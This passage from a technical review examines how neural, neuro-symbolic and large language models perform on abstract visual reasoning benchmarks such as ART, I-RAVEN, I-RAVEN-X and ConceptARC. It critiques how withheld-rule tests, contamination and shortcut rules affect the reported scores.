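ResNet-50 scores 50.1% on distribution of three, where chance is 25%. A solver could get about this score by applying only half of the rule, that no character repeats within a row. The four candidates are the three characters from the first row and one other. Two of them already appear in the second row, so ruling those out and guessing between the remaining two scores 50% on average.

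Eren and colleagues leave Slot-Abstractor out of their comparison on ART, although it did better than SLOT-DWN on every task except same/different. On the distribution-of-three task, SLOT-DWN's reasoning stage uses 1.5 million arithmetic operations, against 232 million for OCRA's. But slot attention takes about 43 billion operations in both networks, so SLOT-DWN's total is only about 0.5% lower.

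OCRA scored 11 to 26 points higher than the slot transformer, and because both start with the same objects, this is the best evidence for the bottleneck. Webb, Mondal and Cohen also replaced the dot product with a trained layer that reduces each pair of objects to one number. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 50.7% on match to sample and from 92.8% to 48.1% on identity rules. Limiting the amount of information was not enough, so the dot-product comparison itself must matter.

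The bottleneck matters less when training includes more characters. With 15 characters, the slot transformer scored 95.8% on distribution of three and OCRA scored 96.1%. Part of this improvement could come from the larger training set, which grew from 360 to 10,000 problems. On identity rules, however, the training set grew only from 8,640 to 10,000 problems, yet the slot transformer improved from 78.3% to 97.2%. The variety of characters therefore seems to matter in itself, in line with the theory of unseen symbols.

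OCRA's advantage over the slot transformer also depends on the images. Webb, Mondal and Cohen made a version of the tasks with three-dimensional shapes, training networks on small and medium rubber cubes and testing them on large metal spheres and cylinders in other colours. OCRA beat the slot transformer on match to sample (93.3% against 87.5%) but not on identity rules (77.1% against 78.8%). Slot-Abstractor beat both models, scoring 96.3% on match to sample and 91.6% on identity rules.

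### What the perception module had already learned

Webb, Mondal and Cohen trained the slot attention module on 180,000 images of Unicode characters, excluding the 100 ART characters and any that closely resembled them. They froze the module before training on the tasks, so the withheld characters were new to the whole network. Slot-Abstractor and SLOT-DWN use the same module, so this also holds for their ART results.

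OCRA's perceptual module had already processed many characters during pre-training. Without pre-training, OCRA had to learn perception from the tasks alone, and its score fell from 85.3% to 58.7% on match to sample and from 92.8% to 53.5% on identity rules. The results show that a network can learn a relation from five objects and apply it to new ones if it can already perceive objects of that kind, but they don't show that five objects are enough to learn perception as well.

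Using a pre-trained module is reasonable, since people also have years of visual experience before they attempt such puzzles. But it makes the comparison with ResNet-50 uneven, because ResNet-50 did not use the module. ESBN's encoder trained only on the tasks, so its near-perfect scores did not benefit from pre-training, though ESBN did receive the objects already separated.

### Matrices with unseen shapes

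Eren and colleagues also tested SLOT-DWN on 3×3 matrices with one object in each panel. One to three rules govern the object's shape, size, grey level and rotation, and each rule runs along the rows, columns or diagonals. The networks were trained on 5,000 puzzles with simple shapes, such as rectangles and triangles, then tested on either new puzzles with those shapes or puzzles with stars and card suits. The table gives accuracy in percent.

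| Network | One rule: trained shapes | One rule: new shapes | Two rules: trained shapes | Two rules: new shapes | Three rules: trained shapes | Three rules: new shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepIQ | 73.3 | 70.2 | 74.1 | 71.9 | 76.0 | 73.2 |
| GAMR | 83.7 | 79.0 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 74.8 | 66.1 |
| SLOT-DWN | 94.4 | 83.8 | 84.7 | 75.9 | 80.3 | 70.4 |
| OCRA | 98.3 | 87.5 | 88.5 | 79.1 | 84.8 | 76.9 |
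| Slot-Abstractor | 99.5 | 92.3 | 92.1 | 80.0 | 88.3 | 78.3 |

The three networks with a relational bottleneck scored 7 to 12 points lower on new shapes. DeepIQ, an older network with a separate part for each attribute, dropped only 2 to 3 points, and with three rules it did better on new shapes than SLOT-DWN.

For this task, the researchers trained slot attention only on the simple shapes, so neither the perception nor the reasoning part of the model had been trained on the new ones. Part of the drop probably comes from perception. For puzzles with one rule, they trained a simple classifier to identify which attribute the rule governed, using SLOT-DWN's binary codes before any look-up table had processed them. On new shapes, its accuracy fell from 57.0% to 44.7% for rules on shape and from 64.8% to 40.1% for rules on rotation, but stayed above 98% for size and grey level. For new shapes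 such as stars, the codes seem to describe size and grey level well, but shape and rotation less reliably.

### Same/different with other kinds of image

All the characters in ART are drawn in a similar style, so the suite doesn't show whether a network can also recognise sameness in objects that look very different. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018) concluded that convolutional networks solve same/different tasks by rote memorisation. Later networks did learn to judge new shapes, but Puebla and Bowers (2022) found that this ability was narrow. Their networks usually classified images that resembled the training images correctly, but often failed when the objects were lines or arrows (*The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory*, 2023). *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for vision networks, therefore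 recommends training on some of its ten kinds of same/different image and testing on others.

*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test with four kinds of object: squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured, textured shapes, and photographs of real objects. Each training set contained 1,200 objects, and "same" meant identical in every pixel.

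ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained on squiggles from random weights scored no better than chance, even on new squiggles. The vision transformer scored 99.6% on new squiggles after pre-training with CLIP, a method that teaches a network to match images with their captions. The table gives the transformer's median accuracy (%) over five runs for every combination.

| Trained on | Squiggles | Characters | Textured shapes | Photographs |
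|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Textured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

The network trained on textured shapes scored 100% on photographs but only 50.0% on squiggles. In its training set, objects that differed in shape also differed in colour and texture, so it could succeed by comparing colours or textures alone. Squiggles have neither, so a network trained on them has to compare shapes. Networks trained on squiggles did well on the other kinds of object, although one of the five runs did much worse.

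We can't conclude that the network learned "same" from the squiggles alone. Tartaglini and colleagues also left the CLIP-trained network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output. The classifier reached 80% to 100% accuracy on new objects of the same kind, so CLIP training had already provided much of the information needed to compare objects. CLIP also trains on such a huge range of images that it is hard to say which objects are new to the network. The ART networks' pre-training is much easier to check, because Webb, Mondal and Cohen chose the images and removed the test characters themselves.

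## Solvers with symbolic rule modules on withheld rule–attribute pairs

A relational bottleneck limits what a network can learn, but the network still has to learn the rules from examples. Other solvers have a separate rule module that their designers write partly or entirely by hand. Several score close to 100% when the test applies a familiar rule to an attribute it never governed in training. Such a score is weaker evidence of learning if the designers supplied the rule in a form that already works for every attribute.

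### From images to a predicted panel

Most of these solvers work in four steps:

1. An image network estimates the probability of each attribute value in each panel.
2. For each attribute, a rule module calculates how well each rule fits the panels.
3. The module applies the best rule to the third row to predict the missing panel.
4. The solver chooses the candidate closest to this prediction.

Suppose that a row contains objects of sizes 1, 3 and 4, but the image network is not quite sure of any of them:

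| Panel | Most likely size | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 (probability 0.9) | 2 (0.1) |
| Second | 3 (0.8) | 2 (0.2) |
| Third | 4 (0.9) | 5 (0.1) |

To score arithmetic on this row, PrAE adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which the first two sizes sum to the third:

- 1 + 3 = 4: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648
- 2 + 2 = 4: 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.018
- 2 + 3 = 5: 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.008

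The total probability for arithmetic is 0.674. Progression by one fits only the sizes 2, 3 and 4, and progression by two fits only 1, 3 and 5, with a probability of 0.072 each. The constant rule fits no combination. If arithmetic is also the most probable rule for the second row, and the third row starts with sizes 2 and 3, the module predicts size 5.

The same calculation works for grey levels, because the formula uses only the numbers. So a module like this can apply arithmetic to colour even if no training puzzle combined the two.

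These solvers also can't use RAVEN's majority-vote shortcut, because they predict the answer before comparing it with any candidate. Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues (2022), in *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, trained their solver, NVSA, only on RAVEN. It scored 87.7% on RAVEN and 88.1% on I-RAVEN.

NVSA replaces PrAE's sums with operations on long vectors. It represents the value *v* as *e*ᵛ, where *e* is a random vector, so a kind of multiplication turns the vectors for 1 and 3 into the vector for 4. One such operation covers every combination of values at once. Given the true attribute values, NVSA's rule module solved 2,000 puzzles in the 3x3Grid layout in about an hour. PrAE's module reached similar accuracy but took 10.7 days when it searched all the combinations.

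### What the designers supply

Hersche's group later built two solvers, Learn-VRF and its successor ARLC, that learn the rules within a fixed formula. *Probabilistic Abduction for Visual Abstract Reasoning via Learning Rules in Vector-symbolic Architectures* (Hersche, di Stefano and colleagues, 2024) introduced Learn-VRF, and *Towards Learning to Reason* (Hersche, Camposampiero and colleagues) compares ARLC with language models. RAISE, from *Towards Generative Abstract Reasoning* (Shi, Li and Xue, 2024), and GenVP, the puzzle-generating network by Basioti and colleagues, learn both the attributes and the rules.

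| Solver | Supplied in advance | Learned or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| PrAE, NVSA | The attributes, the order of their values and every rule | How to recognise the values in images |
| ALANS | The attributes and an algebra for expressing rules | How to recognise the values, and each puzzle's rule within the algebra |
| Learn-VRF, ARLC | The true attribute values and a formula with empty slots | What goes into the slots |
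| RAISE | The number of rules, and rule labels for some or all training puzzles | Features that correspond to attributes, and the rules |
| GenVP | Rule labels for the training puzzles | Features that correspond to attributes, and how to recognise the rules |

Solvers with built-in rules can still be hard to train. PrAE and ALANS learned little of ordinary I-RAVEN in the common set-up for A-I-RAVEN. Shi and colleagues got better results, 85.7% for PrAE and 62.8% for ALANS, by training each on one layout at a time with full rule labels. They also had to start ALANS from its designers' trained weights, because it hardly learned otherwise.

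### NVSA on the left-right layout

Hersche and colleagues tested NVSA on 11 withheld pairs, using I-RAVEN's Left-Right layout. As in Wu and colleagues' tests of SCL, they withheld one pair at a time and tested only on puzzles that contained it. This left about 2,600 to 3,400 training puzzles. The table gives test accuracy in percent. I-RAVEN never applies arithmetic to shape, so that pair could not be tested.

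| Attribute | Constant | Progression | Distribute three | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100 | 81.8 | 100 | – |
| Size | 100 | 100 | 100 | 77.8 |
| Colour | 99.9 | 81.7 | 100 | 80.9 |

They compare these scores with those of LEN and CoPINet, which scored between 22.0% and 38.8% in experiments by Wu and colleagues. This comparison overstates the advantage of built-in rules, because SCL, which has none, averaged 90.0% over nine withheld pairs in what appear to be the same experiments. NVSA averages 95.9% over the nine pairs without arithmetic, so it probably leads the best network without supplied rules by about six points.

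The four scores around 80% are also weaker evidence of generalisation than they seem. Judging by their size, the test sets appear to include every puzzle in which at least one of the two objects follows the withheld pair. In most of these puzzles, the other object follows a familiar rule on that attribute. If I-RAVEN chooses at random which attributes differ between candidates, a solver that ignored only the affected attributes would score about 72%.

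NVSA's rule module already contains every rule, and training changes only the image network, so its failures must come from how that network assigns values to its input. Hersche and colleagues suggest that the network may need progression and arithmetic in training to learn the values properly.

Shape is the clearest example. RAVEN's shapes run from triangle to square, pentagon, hexagon and circle. If progression of shape is missing from training, the remaining rules on shape depend only on whether two shapes are the same. The image network could number the shapes in any order and still solve every training puzzle, but with the wrong order it would get many progressions wrong at test. The other three low scores need a further explanation, because size and colour each still followed at least one training rule that depends on order.

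### A separate test of NVSA's perception

Hersche and colleagues also tested the image network alone, after training it with the true attribute labels. They withheld combinations of values, so the test might contain a shape and a grey level that had each appeared in training, but never on the same object. Accuracy was 0% for all six pairs of attributes they tested.

The cause is that NVSA represents each of the 6,600 combinations of an object's position, shape, size and colour with its own vector, and these vectors are almost unrelated. Learning to produce the vector for a dark square therefore doesn't help with a dark circle. A revised encoding that adds up a separate vector for each attribute raised accuracy to 72.0% on new combinations of colour and shape. Accuracy reached only 15% to 35% on three other pairs of attributes and stayed at 0% on position with shape and on size with shape.

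NVSA generalised much better to panels with more objects than those it was trained on. After training on 2x2Grid panels with one or two objects, its image network correctly read 97.3% of panels with three or four.

NVSA can apply a rule to any attribute, but it fails on new combinations of familiar values. Withholding a rule–attribute pair would not reveal this weakness, because the training puzzles can still contain every combination of values.

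### Learning the rules within a fixed formula

Learn-VRF starts from a formula that adds three terms and subtracts three others:

missing value = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃) − (*c*₄ + *c*₅ + *c*₆)

Each *c* is either a value from one of the context panels or zero. The solver performs the calculation on vectors, like NVSA, but ordinary numbers show how it works:

| Rule | How the formula can express it | Example |
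|---|---|---|
| Constant | The second value in the third row | 5, 5, ? gives 5 |
| Progression | Twice the second value, minus the first | 2, 3, ? gives 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 |
| Arithmetic | The first value plus the second | 2, 3, ? gives 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Distribute three | The sum of the first row, minus the two known values in the third | First row 1, 4, 6; then 6, 1, ? gives 11 − 7 = 4 |

Training determines which panels fill the slots. To choose between its learned rules, the solver uses each one to predict the last panel in each of the first two rows, where it can check the answer. It then gives the most weight to the most accurate rules.

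The rules Learn-VRF learns are easy to inspect because they are formulas. One formula computes arithmetic by adding the first value to the second twice, then subtracting it once. Another takes the first value in the third row, adds the first value in the first row and subtracts the second value in the first row. This gives the right answer for constant, and for distribute three when the values rotate in one direction. Learn-VRF can therefore find a formula that gives correct answers without matching any single rule the puzzle's designers wrote.

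Hersche and colleagues withheld the same 11 pairs as for NVSA, but on the Center layout and with true attribute values instead of images. Learn-VRF scored between 98.8% and 100%. They compared it with a set of ordinary neural networks, one for each attribute, which had scored 97.6% on Center with nothing withheld. On the withheld pairs, these networks scored between 14.8% and 75.0%.

This comparison shows the benefit of sharing rules between attributes, but it doesn't show that the formula is necessary. The network for colour trains only on colour, so it can't learn from progressions of size. The 14.8% on constant shape is far below the 50% that a solver could score by ignoring shape, probably because the network for shape had learned that shape always changes along a row. Hersche and colleagues explain that one network couldn't handle every attribute because the attributes have different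 numbers of values. Padding the shorter lists with unused values would make a single network possible, and that network would be a better control.

The fixed formula also limits which rules Learn-VRF can learn. In the grid layouts, progression and arithmetic of position require logical operations on the set of occupied places, which sums and differences can't express. These rules appear in about a quarter of the puzzles. Learn-VRF scored 73.5% on 2x2Grid and 50.9% on 3x3Grid, compared with 99.1% on Center.

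ARLC extends the formula to 12 slots and has only 480 trainable parameters. Its designers can also fill in the slots by hand, so supplied and learned rules can be compared directly. On Center, ARLC scored 99.6% with supplied rules and 98.4% with learned ones. The difference was larger on I-RAVEN-X, where the rows have ten panels. With values up to 50, the range used in training, supplied rules scored 100% and learned rules averaged 86.3%. With values up to 1,000, the scores were 99.7% and 82.8%. Most of the gap between supplied and learned rules was therefore already present in the trained range. Extending the range lowered accuracy only slightly, partly because Hersche and colleagues supplied vectors for the new values.

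### RAISE and GenVP: two withheld splits

RAISE has to learn the attributes as well as the rules. It turns each panel into eight groups of numbers, which Shi and colleagues call latent concepts. Some of these come to represent an attribute such as size. Four small networks serve as the rules. For each concept, RAISE selects one of the four and uses it to predict that concept in the missing panel.

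Any of RAISE's four networks can act on any concept, so it also has some transfer built in. Its accuracy also depends on rule labels. RAISE scored 99.8% on I-RAVEN's Center layout when trained with labels on 5% of the Center puzzles, and 56.6% when trained without any labels.

GenVP doesn't share a rule detector between attributes in this way. Several predictors each estimate the rules on all the attributes at once, and GenVP combines their estimates.

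Shi and colleagues designed two tests, and Basioti and colleagues later ran both solvers on them. The first test removes one rule–attribute pair from the Center layout. Shi and colleagues identify the pair as constant size. Basioti and colleagues call it constant shape in their set-up but constant size in their results. They also say they followed Shi and colleagues, so constant size is almost certainly right.

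The second test removes arithmetic and distribute three from the shape, size and colour of the inner object in Out-InCenter. That leaves out five rule–attribute pairs rather than six, because arithmetic never governs shape.

The table gives accuracy in percent. Basioti and colleagues used the full test sets, which mix withheld pairs with familiar ones. The table therefore includes rough estimates of the accuracy of a solver that handles every familiar pair perfectly and ignores the attributes with withheld pairs.

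| Layout | Candidates from | Solver that ignores the affected attributes | RAISE | GenVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center | RAVEN | 82–84 | 97.0 | 100 |
| Center | I-RAVEN | 87 | 98.8 | 100 |
| Out-InCenter | RAVEN | 44–50 | 47.0 | 47.5 |
| Out-InCenter | I-RAVEN | 64 | 62.9 | 65.7 |

On Center, both solvers clearly used size in puzzles where it was constant. But GenVP's perfect score does not show that it identified the rule as constant, because it only counts how many rules each candidate produces. It could misclassify constant size as a progression and still pick the right answer.

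On Out-InCenter, both solvers scored almost exactly what they would get by ignoring the affected attributes. There is no sign of transfer in these totals, although some successful transfer could be hidden by errors on familiar pairs. (The I-RAVEN estimate assumes that three of the five attributes that can vary differ between the candidates, chosen at random.)

This second test is much harder than the first for at least three reasons. First, it seems to remove arithmetic from training altogether, because Hersche and colleagues' rule counts for I-RAVEN's test set imply that arithmetic never applies to the outer object. Second, it affects all three attributes of the inner object, so one puzzle can contain up to three withheld pairs. Third, if the rules are equally common, only about a sixth of the original 6,000 puzzles, or around 1,000, have no withheld pair and remain available for training.

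The test therefore combines a missing rule, several missing pairs and a shortage of data. The distribute-three rule still applies to the outer object in training, so a solver could in principle transfer it to the inner one. Separate scores for distribute three and arithmetic would show whether either solver transferred it. Training on 1,000 randomly chosen puzzles with nothing withheld would show how much of the drop comes from the smaller training set.

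Basioti and colleagues also found large drops in accuracy when the rules stayed the same but the images changed. In RAVEN, the outer object in the Out-InCenter layout is always white. When they made it grey in the test images, GenVP's accuracy on the I-RAVEN version of this layout fell from 100% to 33.9%, and RAISE's fell from 97.7% to 28.0%. RAISE's average over all seven layouts fell from 92.3% to 73.8% when objects appeared at new angles, even though no rule governs the angle. Models that learn attributes from images don't need to be given them, but the learned features can fail when an irrelevant detail changes.

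### The dispute over built-in rules

A critic can object that removing puzzles withholds nothing from NVSA's rule module, because progression of colour is in the module before training starts and stays there unchanged. Transfer to a new attribute is then built into the program, so the test can't show that the solver learned it.

The built-in knowledge also makes these solvers harder to use on new kinds of puzzle. Basioti and colleagues argue that it limits how well PrAE and ALANS can adapt. Both need to know where objects can appear in a panel, so neither was suitable for PGM or for Hill and colleagues' analogies. Hersche and colleagues acknowledge in their Learn-VRF paper that NVSA "requires complete knowledge of the problem".

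Solvers with symbolic rule modules are designed to transfer rules between attributes. Every network has built-in assumptions, called its inductive bias, and SCL's shared relationship network is one example. If a rule is independent of the attribute, it makes sense to build that in rather than rely on a network to learn it from a few thousand puzzles. Hersche and colleagues credit Learn-VRF's near-perfect scores to sharing rules across attributes.

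The reply is convincing if the goal is a solver that works on new attributes. It doesn't help if the goal is to find out whether a network can learn that a rule is independent of the attribute, because the designers have already answered that question for it. The results on withheld pairs therefore test different things:

| Solver | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| NVSA | Whether the image network learns usable values without the withheld pair |
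| Learn-VRF | Whether rules learned on some attributes are accurate enough for another, given perfect perception and built-in sharing |
| RAISE | Whether the solver learns attributes and rules that work together in new pairs, with built-in sharing |
| GenVP | Whether the solver can handle a new pair without a shared rule detector |

Only GenVP's result on Center shows success on a withheld pair without sharing built into the rule module, and that pair, constant size, may be one of the easier ones.

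Removing a whole rule, such as progression, from Learn-VRF's training would be a harder test of learning. The formula can express progression, but the solver would have no examples of it. If Learn-VRF still solved progressions of size, it could not be reusing a progression rule learned on another attribute.

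## General-purpose language and vision models: I-RAVEN-X and ConceptARC

Researchers who train their own networks know exactly which rules they have withheld, but they can't know this for general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, which are trained on huge collections of text and images that their developers mostly keep private. Researchers give these models puzzles in a prompt, usually without further training.

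### Out-of-distribution testing without the training data

Nobody outside the company that trained a general-purpose model can check whether a rule was absent from its training data. Simple rules were probably included, since the web is full of number sequences that increase step by step. Researchers therefore look for puzzles the model has probably never encountered, by writing new ones, changing the notation, or using longer rows and larger values than published puzzles do. If accuracy drops, the model may have relied on something specific to the published puzzles, but the new ones may also be harder.

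When a model is tested only on published puzzles, a high score is hard to interpret. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) point out in *I-RAVEN-X* that I-RAVEN's test puzzles and answers are freely available online, so they may have leaked into training data. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) cite reports in *PotARCin* that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 trained on the public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles.

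### Longer rows and larger values in I-RAVEN-X

I-RAVEN-X extends I-RAVEN's single-object Center layout. The model receives the object's shape, size and colour as numbers, so it doesn't have to perceive anything. Hersche and colleagues chose Center partly because earlier work found that GPT-3 could solve most puzzles in the grid layouts from the last row alone, without the two complete rows that show the rule.

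I-RAVEN-X puzzles keep I-RAVEN's four rules but have ten panels per row instead of three, and up to 1,000 values per attribute instead of about ten. Under the arithmetic rule, the last value is either the sum of the first nine or the first value minus the next eight. In one example, the third row starts with 611, and the other eight known values are 551, 2 and six zeros. The answer is 611 − 551 − 2 = 58, but GPT-4 answered 352.

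Camposampiero and colleagues compared two ordinary language models with two reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The table shows what percentage of the attributes governed by the arithmetic rule each model predicted correctly.

| Model | 3 panels per row, range 10 | 10 panels, range 100 | 10 panels, range 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.6 | 25.1 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | 45.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
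| Average, language models | 59.3 | 13.9 | 4.4 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.1 | 63.5 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.8 | 67.7 | 65.8 |
| Average, reasoning models | 80.5 | 65.6 | 63.0 |

The paper mainly compares the first and last columns, between which the average fell from 59.3% to 4.4% for the language models and from 80.5% to 63.0% for the reasoning models. But both the row length and the range of values change between these columns. Between the last two columns, only the range changes, and the average fell by about nine points for the language models and three for the reasoning models. Most of the drop therefore comes between the first two columns, where the rows become longer and the range grows from 10 to 100, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

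A wider range also means more non-zero numbers to add, because of how the generator chooses them. It draws the nine numbers one at a time and keeps their sum within the range, so a few large numbers soon use up the range and most of the rest are zeros. We estimate that an arithmetic row has about five non-zero numbers to add when the range is 100 and about seven when it is 1,000. Testing three-panel rows with a range of 1,000 would isolate the effect of large values. Ten-panel rows with a range of 10 would come close to isolating the effect of row length, although only about three of the nine numbers would usually be non-zero.

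The comparison also understates the advantage of reasoning models, because GPT-4 and Llama-3 received one attribute at a time and answered seven times, with the most common answer counted, whereas the reasoning models received all three attributes together and answered once. When GPT-4 received all the attributes together, its arithmetic accuracy on the original puzzles fell from 73.6% to 27.2%.

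### Choosing the right answer without arithmetic

GPT-4 still chose the right candidate in 76.6% of the puzzles with a range of 1,000, although it got only 8.4% of the arithmetic attributes right. This is possible because many puzzles don't need arithmetic. Shape never follows that rule, and if the rules are equally common, size and colour each follow it in a quarter of the puzzles. I-RAVEN-X also generates its candidates with I-RAVEN's method, so a solver that gets one attribute wrong can still guess between two candidates. A solver that failed at all arithmetic but got everything else right would score

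(¾ + ¼ × ½)² ≈ 76.6%.

GPT-4 scored exactly this figure and Llama-3 scored 74.2%, so both were about as accurate as a solver that can't do arithmetic.

The reasoning models did only slightly better, with o3-mini scoring 80.6% and R1 82.8%. If all their mistakes had been on arithmetic, they would have scored about 90%, so they probably also made errors on the easier rules. Receiving all the attributes at once may have contributed to those errors.

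### Irrelevant attributes and blurred values

A vision system's output can include irrelevant details and uncertain values. To imitate this in text, Camposampiero and colleagues added up to ten attributes with random values. They also made the values uncertain by spreading the probability over neighbouring numbers. *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, gives an example in which a panel has the value 289 with probability 0.06, 290 with 0.52 and 291 with 0.42.

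The table gives accuracy in percent on puzzles with a range of 1,000. "Answer" is the share of puzzles in which the model chose the right candidate. The o3-mini figures are for medium effort.

| Added difficulty | o3-mini, answer | o3-mini, arithmetic | R1, answer | R1, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 60.8 | 82.8 | 65.8 |
| Ten irrelevant attributes | 69.8 | 45.6 | 77.0 | 53.6 |
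| Strong blurring | 75.6 | 53.2 | 63.0 | 46.4 |
| Both | 17.0 | 41.1 | 23.2 | 45.3 |

Camposampiero and colleagues conclude that the models can't explore several uncertain outcomes at once, but these puzzles don't require that. Even with the strongest blurring, the correct value has at least 51% of the probability, so a solver could recover the original puzzle by taking the most probable value in each panel.

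The researchers also suggest that the complexity of the prompt may be the cause, which seems plausible. The grid has 29 known panels with 13 attributes each, or 377 values. If every value is spread over three numbers, each with its own probability, the prompt contains more than 1,100 numbers plus their probabilities.

The two measures of accuracy are also hard to reconcile. Adding blurring to the irrelevant attributes reduced o3-mini's arithmetic accuracy by less than five points, but its share of correct answers fell by 53 points to near chance. The model could therefore still work out some rules. Either it failed on the easier ones, or it made errors in turning its predictions into a choice. Accuracy for each of the other rules would distinguish between these explanations.

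The models in these tests date from 2023 to early 2025, so the scores don't describe current models.

### ConceptARC: one concept in many puzzles

François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 and later renamed it ARC-AGI-1. Each task has a few pairs of coloured grids that show the same transformation, such as removing the largest object. The solver must work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. There are no candidate answers to choose from, so the solver must produce every cell correctly.

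*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) describes a set of tasks in the same format as ARC but easier, since ARC may have been too hard to be informative. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with ten tasks per concept and three test grids per task. A solver that understands a concept should be able to apply it in all ten tasks, even though the objects and transformations differ.

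*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4V, given ConceptARC tasks as images, did much worse than the text-only GPT-4. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) found the same difference between image and text input in later models. The text version represents each colour as a digit. The table gives the percentage of test grids that each solver completed correctly on one attempt.

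| Solver | Text | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | – | 73.0 | – |

The models often got even the grid size wrong when they received an image. Python helped o3 most, because it could write programs to analyse the image.

### The intended rule or a shortcut

Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state their rules, and judged whether each was the intended one. In one task, the solver must output the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude's rule was to find the digits that appeared least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but it depends on which digit happens to stand for each colour.

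About 27% of o3's correct text answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's correct answers. The figure for people is less certain because the researchers couldn't classify 19% of the rules people gave.

The comparison also isn't like for like, because people saw colours and the models received digits, which offer extra patterns to exploit. But the digits probably don't explain all the shortcuts, because averaged over the concepts, about 30% of the models' rules that fitted the examples were unintended with text input and 27% with images.

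With images, the models stated the intended rule more often than they completed the grid correctly. Gemini stated the rule for 23.5% of the test grids but completed only 5.8% of them correctly, while o3 stated it for 40.0% and completed 29.2% correctly. Accuracy alone can therefore overestimate how well a model grasps the rules with text inputs and underestimate it with images.

A stated rule may not be the one the model used. To check this, Beger and colleagues compared stated rules with answers and found that the two matched in more than 90% of the cases they examined. However, on a smaller set of 48 test grids, the stated rule fell into the same category in all three runs only slightly more than half the time.

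In a preliminary experiment, the same researchers replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "@". The puzzles stayed the same, but the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. The researchers suggest that training on ARC tasks had overfitted the model to the digits. Models may instead handle grids of digits better because digits are more common in tables or because the tokeniser treats symbols less consistently. Reassigning the digits to different colours would help to separate these explanations, since the grids would still use digits.

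### New tasks for the same concepts

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates new ConceptARC tasks by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action to perform on them. To create an "inside and outside" task, for example, the program might draw a hollow rectangle with markers inside and around it, select the markers inside, and turn them green. Changing the selection to objects above a reference object gives an "above and below" task.

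Mondorf and colleagues generated 100 tasks for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts and checked them all by hand. Eight reasoning models with publicly available weights averaged 54.4% on the original ConceptARC tasks and 31.2% on the new ones. The researchers can't rule out that the models had trained on the original tasks, which have been public since 2023.

The new tasks may be harder, though, so the 23-point difference can't be taken as a measure of contamination. For instance, the answer to a counting task in the original set is usually a separate bar that shows the count, whereas in the new set it is coloured bars or stripes drawn over the input grid. The models also ranked in a similar order on both sets. Testing people on both would help show how much of the drop comes from difficulty.

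Qwen3.5-27B did best on the new tasks, with 63.5% accuracy. It did well on "center" (83.3%), which depends on where something is, but poorly on "same and different" (36.3%) and "count" (33.3%), which require comparing or counting objects.

Each new task has ten test grids, so the researchers could also measure how consistently a model applied a rule. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one grid in 93.2% of tasks but all ten in only 23.2%. A partial rule, a shortcut or occasional slips could produce this pattern. Even a model that applied the right rule but had a 10% chance of a slip on each grid would solve all ten in only 35% of tasks. Repeating the same grids could help distinguish these explanations, because a wrong rule should tend to fail on the same grids each time.

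Mondorf and colleagues also examined the vectors inside Qwen3.5-27B after it had processed the examples. They measured how often the vectors for two tasks that shared an action, such as moving or recolouring an object, were closer together than those for tasks with different actions. At the most strongly organised layer, this happened 73.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure for tasks that shared a concept was 64.5%. The result for actions hardly changed when they compared only tasks with visually similar grids, so it probably reflects more than appearance. They haven't shown that the model uses this structure to solve the tasks.

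### Using one rule in five ways

Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested newer models on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 84% to 89% of the test grids correctly, so the ordinary version of the test can no longer distinguish them well. The researchers therefore asked each model to use the same rule in five other ways:

- write a program that carries out the transformation
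- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow the rule
- create a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

The five models in the study, which also included Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of tasks. These scores were 25 to 52 points lower than the models' ordinary accuracy.

The scoring accounts for part of this drop. If a model passed each test 85% of the time and its errors were independent, it would pass all five on 44% of tasks, so the researchers report a similar baseline for each model. Chance also affected which tasks a model passed. GPT-5.4 passed 185 tasks in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both.

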